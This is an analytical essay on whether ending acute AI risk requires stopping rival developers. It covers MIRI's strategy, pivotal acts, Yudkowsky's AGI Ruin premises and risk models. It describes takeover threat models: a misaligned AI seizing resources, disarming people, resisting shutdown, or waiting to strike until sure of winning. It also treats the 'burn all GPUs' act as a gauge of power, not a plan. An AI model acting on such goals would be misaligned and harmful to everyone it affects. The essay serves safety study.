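# The claim that ending acute AI risk requires stopping rival AI development

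## What it would mean to end the acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI). The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky and his colleagues hold that building one safe AI would not be enough to end the period, because somebody will eventually build an unsafe one as long as other developers remain free to do so. MIRI's view of who would stop them has changed considerably over the years.

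### Why one AI might be enough to kill everyone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including those of a chemist, a programmer or a military planner. A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than people in every strategically important activity, including research and persuasion. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research.

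*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* calls an AI system aligned if its behaviour fits what somebody in particular values, whether that is one person, an organisation or all of humanity. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests, but it need not be malicious.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, rather than merely a nuisance, because an AI can have any goal, its goal will by default be more or less random, and most random goals destroy humanity. He says this in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post about MIRI's vocabulary, and refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" for the reasoning. Roughly, the reasoning is that whatever an AI's ultimate goal, more energy, raw materials and computing power will help it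 achieve that goal, and it will fail if people switch it off. It therefore has a reason to take the resources that people live on and to disarm anyone who might interfere. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

An AI of modest ability would lose a contest with humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that to win, an AI would need the deep understanding of many fields that lets people make and carry out complex long-term plans. A superintelligence has that understanding by definition, and if it won even once, nobody would be left to try again.

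The word "random" is the part of this argument most open to doubt, since developers train their systems towards particular behaviour. But the claim about rivals requires only that some developer gets the goals of a superintelligence badly wrong, which is much less than Bensinger asserts. Another participant in the same discussion objected that many AIs would be unlikely to all agree on destroying humanity, and Bensinger answered that he did not see why agreement among them mattered. He is right that the argument requires only one such AI to succeed. Whether other AIs with other goals could stop it is a separate and important question.

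### The 2017 "strategic background"

The idea of a risk period that someone has to end is a little older than MIRI's phrase. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) worried that many AI projects would be unable or unwilling to make their systems controllable, so one careful project would not be enough to end the risk. (A fast takeoff is a rapid rise from ordinary to overwhelming AI capability.) Dewey identified four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that draws its power from AI, and some other decisive technological advantage.

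MIRI (2017) discussed a version of the AI-empowered project in the "strategic background" to its December fundraising appeal. MIRI started with the outcome it wanted and repeatedly asked what would most likely have come just before it. This produced a chain of eight steps, which is easier to follow starting from the step closest to the present.

In MIRI's scenario, researchers first steer the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. A project then builds AGI, understanding well which parts of the system are working on which problems, and with enough of a lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI called such a project "operationally adequate". It needed strong security, research kept closed to outsiders, ample resources, a commitment to the common good, priority for alignment work, and a trustworthy command. In a later exchange under *Two clarifications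 about “Strategic Background”*, a MIRI representative explained that a trustworthy command meant, among other things, that managers without technical training could not overrule technical leaders who needed to abort the project or delete its code. In 2017, MIRI thought that no existing project met all these conditions.

In MIRI's plan, the project first builds a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. It uses this system for a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks to develop a "risk-mitigating technology" that ends the period. In the stable period that follows, people can take their time learning to align far more ambitious systems and deciding what long-run future they want before anyone commits humanity to one. MIRI chose this order because it expected irreversible decisions made under heavy time pressure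 to turn out catastrophically.

In 2017 MIRI described the acute risk period only loosely, as a time when the chance of catastrophe from AGI forces people to act in haste. Later explanations by MIRI writers define it more sharply, as the period in which somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI. (Some of these writers use the phrase more broadly, to include other ways a few people might kill everyone, such as biological weapons.) On the sharper definition, the period ends when nobody can destroy the world with AGI any longer. Discovering how to align an AGI would not be enough to end it, because a developer might ignore the discovery or never hear of it. AGI may well exist in the stable period that follows.

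MIRI was vague about the decisive step. It wrote in 2017 that several plausible future technologies could end the period but named none of them, so readers cannot tell whether the technology would destroy other people's computers, shield the world from other people's AIs, or give governments the means to police a ban. The whole sequence of steps was also only MIRI's "mainline" success scenario, and in a footnote, MIRI allowed for other paths that were less probable but still worth some of the world's effort.

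MIRI corrected two misreadings in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. One was that the eight steps were MIRI's organisational plan, as if MIRI meant to build an AGI and use it on the world. At least two people had read them this way. The steps were a forecast of the least surprising way for things to have gone well, if they do go well in the end. MIRI's own work concerned only the most immediate step, which was to steer the field towards designs that people can align.

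"Minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" refers to the system's capabilities. At least two people misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI was recommending as little alignment work as possible, followed by immediate use. Each additional capability that developers have to align makes the work harder and adds ways to fail, so they should leave out any that the task does not need, while still doing the most thorough safety work they can. MIRI also did not consider limited capability a safety measure in itself. One reader asked about a developer who knows of an unsolved problem and keeps the system too small for it to appear. The reply was that anyone who has to rely heavily on this with a first AGI is probably in a very bad position, because the system should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than intended.

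### Pivotal acts

MIRI usually calls the step that ends the acute risk period a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. "Pivotal" originally covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including the destruction of the world. This left no short word for the good events alone, so Bensinger revised the entry in November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to reserve "pivotal act" for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky called the term "guarded" from the start because he expected people to stretch it, arguing that a favourite project that turned out not to matter much was still relevant in some indirect way. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis is a pivotal act, because both would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

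The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up or another card stops the game. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing would be just as momentous, though not necessarily good.

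Under this definition, a pivotal act does not have to stop anyone from building AI. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they complete centuries of alignment research while the rest of the world completes very little. Rivals remain free to build, but the researchers are far enough ahead to have time to check their work. Another example, a limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, does stop rivals. Yudkowsky considers a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies a borderline case. In later debate, people have mostly used "pivotal act" more narrowly than Arbital defines it, to mean a single large action, usually by one developer with an AGI, that ends the acute risk period.

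People have also stretched the term "pivotal act" in the other direction. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that they use it for anything that delays AGI by years or decades. A reply to the post allows that a delay can count if a second plan uses the time gained to achieve lasting safety. For example, six years is enough if the second plan needs six years. Without a second plan, the danger returns when the delay ends.

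### From one project to a worldwide halt

MIRI had changed course several times before it gave up on its 2017 research programme, according to the strategy update that its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published in January 2024. The founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with extinction risks and clear reasoning. It then took up mathematical research on the foundations of alignment, and in 2017 it began a research push that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that this push had "largely failed".

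The update made policy and public communication MIRI's top priorities. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Bourgon acknowledges that this was a reversal. Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI, because such an agreement seemed so obviously hard to reach and enforce. It changed course because it had lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, adds that the halt would have to last "a very long time", long enough for the world to find some realistic way forward.

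MIRI (2024) stated the objective more bluntly that May in its communications strategy. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believed "nothing less" would prevent the destruction of humanity. It also made the smaller request that governments and AI companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical arrangements that would let them halt dangerous development quickly if they later decided to. MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, so the halt is supposed to end some day.

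Even inside MIRI, people disagree about how far all this follows from the danger itself. Lisa Thiergart, who led its research, dissented in a note to the update. She expected more from technical work that could support regulation and from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies. A reader argued in the comments that a field can look hopeless until shortly before somebody solves it, as physics did before special relativity, and that ten years might be enough for alignment. If that is right, the case for a very long halt is considerably weaker. The case for doing something about careless rivals weakens much less, because some developer may decline to use the solution.

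So MIRI changed its mind about who should act and with what. In 2017 it thought the most likely actor was a single well-run project with its own AGI, and by 2024 it thought the most likely actor was a group of governments working together without AGI. A halt would also bind everyone, including the most careful developer, whereas the earlier scenario depended on that developer going ahead.

### Prevention, defence and deterrence

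Stopping other developers is one way to keep a misaligned superintelligence from killing everyone, and people have proposed at least two alternatives.

Prevention stops people from building or running a dangerous AI. For example, inspectors might find a forbidden training run in a data centre and cut the power. Defence leaves developers free to build and limits the harm a dangerous AI can do. A city might fit its hospitals and offices with good air filters, so that an engineered germ infects few people even if an AI releases it. Deterrence discourages an action by threatening to punish whoever takes it, as when a government announces it will retaliate against any state whose AI attacks its power grid.

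"Deterrence" can mean using threats to stop others from attacking, or to stop them from building a superintelligence at all. If a government threatens to bomb any data centre where somebody starts to train one, and the threat works, the result is prevention by threat, which keeps superintelligence from being built just as inspectors cutting the power would. An agreement not to build one, if the parties keep it, is prevention by consent. It becomes coercive prevention only when the parties enforce it on somebody who never agreed.

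Threatening rivals to deter an attack is different from threatening them to deter development. By then the dangerous AI exists, and everyone's survival depends on it holding back or on its owner being able to restrain it. Only this kind of deterrence, together with defence, is an alternative to prevention. Anyone who proposes a treaty instead of stopping rivals has already accepted that rivals must be stopped and is proposing a gentle way to do it.

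In practice, defence and prevention mix. If a city's filters and a country's hardened computer networks could withstand ten unsafe AIs but not a thousand, the defence would work only if somebody kept the number down, which is prevention. A critic of pivotal acts, writing under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, compares AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station, which comes from many modest interventions and layers of protection that keep a failure from spreading, and rarely from one heroic act. The comparison is good, but a power station has both kinds of layer. The containment building is a defence, and the law against running a reactor without a licence is prevention. The comparison therefore counts against relying on one grand act, but it doesn't show whether the other layers would be enough without prevention.

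### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that ending the acute risk period requires stopping rivals has a stronger and a weaker version, and people often attack one when the claim's defenders mean the other.

In its weak form, the claim is that the building of dangerous AI must somehow stop everywhere that anyone is capable of it. A treaty, national laws, a credible threat or a pivotal act would each satisfy this. Someone could agree that nobody should build a machine that kills everyone and still deny that preventing dangerous AI is indispensable. They could argue that a prepared world could survive an AI able to kill everyone in an unprepared one, because its defences would hold or because the AI could be deterred from attacking.

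The strong form of the claim is that the leading developer must stop its rivals, by force if needed. This requires several premises that the weak form does not: that governments will not act in time, that rivals will not agree to stop, that the leader will have an AI powerful and safe enough to stop them, and that the attempt will not itself cause a disaster. MIRI's 2017 scenario leans towards the strong form because it has a single project in the lead, although it does not mention force. Yudkowsky's better-known 2022 argument leans further towards it. MIRI's policy since the 2024 announcement, including the treaty it later drafted, requires only the weak form.

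Andrew Critch, a researcher who would prefer that many institutions bring about the same result through many separate acts, objects to the strong form of the claim. Even if his objections are entirely correct, the weak form could still be true. Only an effective defence, or a deterrent that works against the AI itself, would refute the weak form.

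## The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the case is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Most of them concern the difficulty of aligning a powerful AI. Items 4 to 7 concern the other people who might build one, and they rely on item 3, which is about having only one chance. Yudkowsky calls the list poorly organised and doesn't lay these items out as a proof. Put in order, they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

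1. One failure is fatal. If somebody runs a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI, everyone dies and nobody can learn from the mistake.
2. The ability to build such an AI spreads. Soon after one developer has it, several others do too.
3. Some of the developers who acquire the ability will be careless with it.
4. No measure that leaves those developers free to build is enough to keep people alive.
5. So if people are to survive, something must stop the careless developers.

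### The four premises

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail. Yudkowsky thinks people would learn to align a superintelligence within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. They can learn from weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time they run one that could kill everyone, which he calls the "first critical try".

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded to the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, speaking for themselves and not for the company. Their comments on the first critical try mostly agree with Yudkowsky. One points out that if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction, the statement is a truism. That is fair, so the premise has content only if developers will build AI that dangerous. The same respondent thought it very likely, but not certain,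 that a failed attempt at alignment would be as irrecoverable as making no attempt. If some failures are survivable, the first premise is too strong as stated.

For the second premise, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He expects this because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. The real rate is an empirical question, but a slower spread would only give people longer to prepare.

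Item 4 also contains an easily missed exception. Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. That is close to the halt MIRI has asked for since 2024. Yudkowsky therefore sets a very demanding condition for an agreement but doesn't show that it is impossible to meet. The DeepMind comments on this item range from "unclear" to "mostly disagree". One respondent thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time.

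A developer can be careless in the third premise's sense without being stupid or malicious. Yudkowsky's example was Facebook's AI research laboratory, whose leaders dismissed talk of AGI safety, but a developer who takes the danger seriously may also go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the main example, the three take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule set in their joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

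Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not findings. The useful result is the gap between the pace each laboratory chooses for itself and the slower pace all three would choose together. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Adding more laboratories raises the total risk in the calibrated cases, so the spread of the ability makes carelessness worse.

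Commercial motives may also encourage safety. A critic of pivotal acts, commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, expects developers to care more about alignment as their systems grow more powerful, because aligned systems perform better. The critic doesn't claim that this incentive will be enough. Because the premise is about the worst case, the incentive would have to influence even the least careful developer, and average behavior could improve a great deal without that happening.

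The argument depends most on the fourth premise, but items 4 to 7 support it less than the others. In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't solve the problem by building an AI too weak to hurt anyone. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but won't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. This rules out only AIs that do nothing about the danger. Air filters, patched software and AIs that search for intruders don't stop rivals from building AI, but they might still limit what a rival's AI could do.

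Yudkowsky relies on item 2 against measures like these. It claims that a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power. In his example, the AI orders proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them, which starts the construction of microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. The DeepMind respondents largely accepted the general claim, although one remarked that it depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". The premise therefore depends on how capable the first dangerous AIs are compared with the defences they meet, which only evidence about particular attacks and defences can settle.

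### "Burn all GPUs"

In item 6, Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion than the one above. He writes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI builds microscopic machines that spread through the open air and destroy all graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most large AIs.

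Yudkowsky is not proposing this. He believes every pivotal act he knows of is currently politically unacceptable, so he chose an example he could disown when somebody objected. He also thinks it would be a poor choice because machines that search for chips all over the world would run into many complications and be needlessly hard to align.

Yudkowsky uses the example of an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world to gauge how powerful an AI would have to be to stop rival AI development. When somebody suggests a way to keep an AI safe, he asks how it would help align an AI that powerful. Many proposals fail this test because they work only on AIs too weak for the task.

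Some readers have still taken the example as a plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch says the passage could certainly be read as advice to AGI developers, and objects that a lab intending to carry out such a plan would create a lot of fear.

Even as a gauge of the power required, the example shows less than Yudkowsky wants. If burning all GPUs would be enough, the power needed to do that is only an upper limit. Yudkowsky calls it a "mild overestimate", but nothing in the example rules out a far easier act. A comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests an act that is at least less destructive. An AGI would help people build fast-running software copies of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers would then watch AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would leave most of the world's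 chips intact, but it still requires an AI whose neuroscience and engineering are far beyond ours, so it hardly lowers the power required.

### Why a weak AI might not be enough

Yudkowsky thinks nothing much easier would work because, as he claims in item 7, there are no "weak pivotal acts". A pivotal act is weak if the AI performing it is so limited that it would be harmless even if its goals were wrong. Yudkowsky calls such an AI passively safe.

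People often apply "weak" to the act instead of the AI. *is this a weak pivotal act* asks why tiny robots that eat only "evil AGIs" wouldn't count as a weak pivotal act, and whether the problem is that hunting is too active or that it is illegal. Neither objection matters here. An AI that could design such robots and teach them to tell an evil AGI from a harmless one could also do many other things, including killing people.

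Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that nobody is stopping all the rivals today. If people could do so without AI, they should do it now. In his view they can't, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, so those people would need an AI that can do things they can't work out for themselves. That AI would be able to defeat capable people who are resisting it, so it couldn't be safe just because it was weak.

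This is persuasive about a small group acting alone, but weaker as a claim about everyone, because "can't" may mean that people lack the power or that they lack the will. Governments already have the physical means to close data centres and restrict chip sales, but they mostly lack agreement. A fairly weak AI might help them agree, for instance by producing convincing demonstrations of misalignment. Yudkowsky mocks a related hope, that GPT-4 could improve public reasoning by posting scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He replies that this would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

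The DeepMind respondents were divided on item 7. Some accepted it if the act had to be a single decisive move, or had to prevent every other AGI from existing. One rejected it because a technical solution might need little general-purpose agency or no AI at all. A comment on item 5 suggests that narrow AI could help people cooperate. So item 7 is plausible for a laboratory that must overpower everyone else, but much less plausible for a group of governments that already control the territory where the chips are.

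### A simple model

The last three premises involve quantities that are easier to judge separately. Let *a* be the number of attempts each year to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt yields a hostile misaligned AI, and *s* the chance that such an AI beats the defences. The yearly risk is then

*h* = *a* × *m* × *s*

and the risk over *T* years is

1 − exp(−*hT*).

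Strictly, *h* is a hazard rate, the rate at which the catastrophe occurs given that it hasn't occurred yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same formula to losing control of AI. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe in that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly below 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

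Nobody knows the true values of *a*, *m* and *s*, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there are five attempts a year, one in five produces a hostile AI, and the defences stop nine out of ten of those. Then *h* is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the risk over ten years is 63 per cent. The risk is this high despite good defences because they face about ten hostile AIs in a decade.

To hold the ten-year risk to 5 per cent, *h* must fall to about 0.005. If only the defences improve, *s* must be about 0.5 per cent, which means the defences must stop 199 out of 200 hostile AIs. Prevention lowers *a*, and shared safety methods lower *m*. Because the three quantities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by the same proportion has the same effect.

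| What changes | *a* | *m* | *s* | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Prevention only | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 5% |
| Shared safety methods only | 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 5% |
| Defence only | 5 | 0.2 | 0.005 | about 5% |
| All three, each cut by a factor of about 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.074 | 0.037 | about 5% |

The last row suggests that many moderate measures could work in place of one heroic act, but their cuts to the hazard have to be substantial. One participant in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if combined. In the model, ten measures that each lower the hazard by 1 per cent leave 90 per cent of it in place.

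Yudkowsky would put both *m* and *s* close to 1, because he thinks a superintelligence built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. Five attempts a year would then give a 99 per cent chance of extinction within a year, and keeping the ten-year risk to 5 per cent would allow only about one attempt every two centuries. Until somebody learns to align such a system, prevention is his only tool, whereas someone who starts with 0.2 and 0.1 has three. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals must be stopped comes from this difference.

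The effect of prevention also depends on which attempts it removes. Suppose four careful developers make four of the five yearly attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a hostile AI, and a reckless developer makes the fifth, with an 80 per cent chance. The average chance is still 20 per cent. If only the four careful developers stop, the number of attempts falls by four-fifths, but the ten-year risk falls only from 63 to 55 per cent. If only the reckless one stops, the risk falls to 18 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends comparing interventions by the full risk because preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain possible.

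The formula ties all the danger to new attempts, a simplification that matters for a halt. Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having an existing model in use. A ban on training removes only step hazard, so if the models already running are dangerous, people would have to switch them off too. If rivals are only slowed down, they still take the same steps, so step hazard falls only if people use the extra time to make the later steps safer.

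### If the risk falls over time

A constant risk of catastrophe, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. *Survival Strategies* (2008) explains that the chance of surviving *n* years approaches zero as *n* grows unless each year is perfectly safe. A risk of 5 per cent a decade comes to 40 per cent over a century. The claim that somebody will eventually build an unsafe AI and succeed rests on this arithmetic. The argument counts against imperfect prevention as much as imperfect defence, because a ban that lets one attempt through every four years also leaves a constant risk.

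But the hazard may fall. Suppose it is 0.1 in the first year and halves each year after. The sum 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on never exceeds 0.2, so the risk for all time is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. *Survival Strategies* expresses the total hazard as an equivalent number of years at the starting rate, which is 1/(1 − *b*) if each year's hazard is *b* times the last. With halving, that is two years. If the hazard falls by only 10 per cent a year, it is ten years, and the total risk is 63 per cent.

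*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that long-term survival is possible if and only if the hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. If the hazard falls towards zero too slowly, the total is infinite. In one of the paper's examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures reduce the danger by a factor proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Survival is possible if the danger from technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster, even with the same safety measures.

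The second premise suggests that *h* will rise at first, because more developers can make attempts. If attempts grow by 20 per cent a year and nothing else changes, the ten-year risk in the illustration rises from 63 to 93 per cent. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) finds a similar effect for any technology that lets each of many actors end civilisation. If a civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of such actors, it has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years when that number grows by 1 per cent a year.

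So the claim that rivals must be stopped fails if safety methods and defences improve fast enough to more than offset the growth in attempts, and then keep improving. If attempts grow by a fifth each year, *m* × *s* has to shrink each year by a sixth to keep the hazard constant, or by more than half to halve it.

Gan's scenario gives some idea of how fast the danger could shrink. Its most capable AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as a safety limit close to 1 per cent a month allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17 months, even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to the research. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

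Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful because, in their model, richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. But the safety policy in that model may include bans on risky production processes. If a ban lowers the hazard, someone has been made to stop, which supports the claim. Only a fall in the hazard while developers remain free to build would refute it.

Halting progress does not guarantee safety either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once a risky technology exists, further progress can lower the risk. For AI, this means that if many people could already build a dangerous system, a freeze on progress would come too late unless it also kept them from using what they knew.

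### If the attempts share a weakness

The formula treats attempts to build AI as independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that the chances of avoiding different disasters can't generally be multiplied when the disasters share causes. These attempts do share causes, such as training data and published methods, and they face the same defences.

There is some evidence that AIs from different companies fail in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Because these studies measured wrong answers rather than hostile goals, they make it only plausible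 that dangerous failures would be correlated too.

Correlation between attempts lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, if the averages stay the same. In an extreme case, *s* is 0.1 because there is a 10 per cent chance that the defences are useless against every hostile AI and a 90 per cent chance that they stop all of them. The ten-year risk is then about 10 per cent instead of 63, because if the first hostile AI fails, the rest will too.

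In this case, survival is also evidence that the defences work. After two safe years, the chance that they are useless drops from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. This holds only if hostile AIs attacked during those years and were as capable as later ones. If an AI is waiting until it is sure of winning, safe years are not evidence that the defences would stop it.

Partial prevention reduces risk less when attempts are correlated. If attempts are independent, cutting them from five a year to one every two years lowers the ten-year risk from 63 to about 10 per cent. In the correlated case, the same cut lowers the risk only from 10 to about 6 per cent, because a single hostile AI is enough if the defences are useless.

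Extra layers of defence add very little if every layer relies on AI models with the same blind spot. If the layers were independent and each stopped nine hostile AIs out of ten, two would together stop 99 out of 100, and the ten-year risk would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent. A third would bring it to 1 per cent.

The risk is higher still if the defenders' AIs share a flaw with the hostile one, because attempts would then tend to go wrong when the defences are weak. Suppose that half the time *m* is 0.38 and *s* is 0.19, and the other half *m* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.01. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, but the chance that a given attempt ends in disaster rises from 2 to 3.6 per cent.

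### What the premises support

With the fourth premise adjusted to allow for a falling hazard, the argument supports a weak form of the claim. Unless safety methods and defences make the yearly hazard fall fast enough while everyone remains free to build, people will survive in the long run only if attempts by careless developers become extremely rare and keep getting rarer. This concerns only AIs powerful enough to kill everyone and developers who are likely to get them wrong, so it doesn't rule out weaker AIs, or a powerful one whose developer could show it was safe. The argument doesn't show that people will manage to stop the careless developers, or that every way of doing so would be justified.

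The premises don't establish who should stop rival AI development or how, and it is easy to assume an answer without noticing. *AGI Ruin* does this between items 5 and 6, and a passage in *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* does it in two sentences. The first is that if a bunch of people deploy AGI, at least one of them will destroy the world. The second, which the passage calls "the obvious next thought", is that one of the first AGI groups must therefore find a fast way to prevent AGI from spreading. But the first sentence doesn't imply that an AGI group has to do this, or that anyone should wait until AGI exists, since governments could begin earlier.

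The DeepMind respondents disagreed with item 6 more than with almost anything else on the list, yet they accepted in their summary that it is necessary to end the acute risk period. They objected to the assumption that a few people would end it through one unilateral action. A respondent who strongly rejected pivotal acts still expected prevention, with most of the world opposing building a tremendously ambitious AGI and people representing that majority getting others not to build or deploy it.

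## How fast the ability to build dangerous AI spreads

The second premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that other developers soon follow the leader. He estimated that five would do so within two years, and elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he imagines an open-source group catching up after one year. He doesn't derive these numbers, and nobody can check them directly because nobody has built an AI that could destroy the world. Researchers can only measure how long developers take to match one another's existing models.

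The premise requires only that other developers reach a fixed level of capability, the level at which a misaligned AI could kill everyone. A developer can reach it even while falling further behind the leader every year.

### How far behind the followers are

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale for comparing models that were never run on the same tests. They assume a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

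OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index. By 20 April 2026, less than nine months later, at least five other developers had models that score 150 or more: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. The scores are uncertain by several points, so Moonshot and Alibaba, which only just reached 150, may not have matched GPT-5. Meta owns Facebook, Yudkowsky's example of a careless follower. Meta's April 2026 model scores about the same as one Anthropic released two months earlier. If dangerous capabilities spread as quickly as these test scores have, the two-year estimate is too long.

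Those six companies are all rich, so to see when a capability reaches everyone else, researchers look at open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in one in twenty statistical resamplings. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

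Epoch AI thinks even four months may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

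The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag separately for cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and it doesn't know whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

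In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, using a newer Z.ai model and a different index. A lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

### Why the computing power needed keeps falling

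Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and better algorithms or data reduce the number needed to reach the same ability. If that number falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The premise depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of *g* differ enormously.

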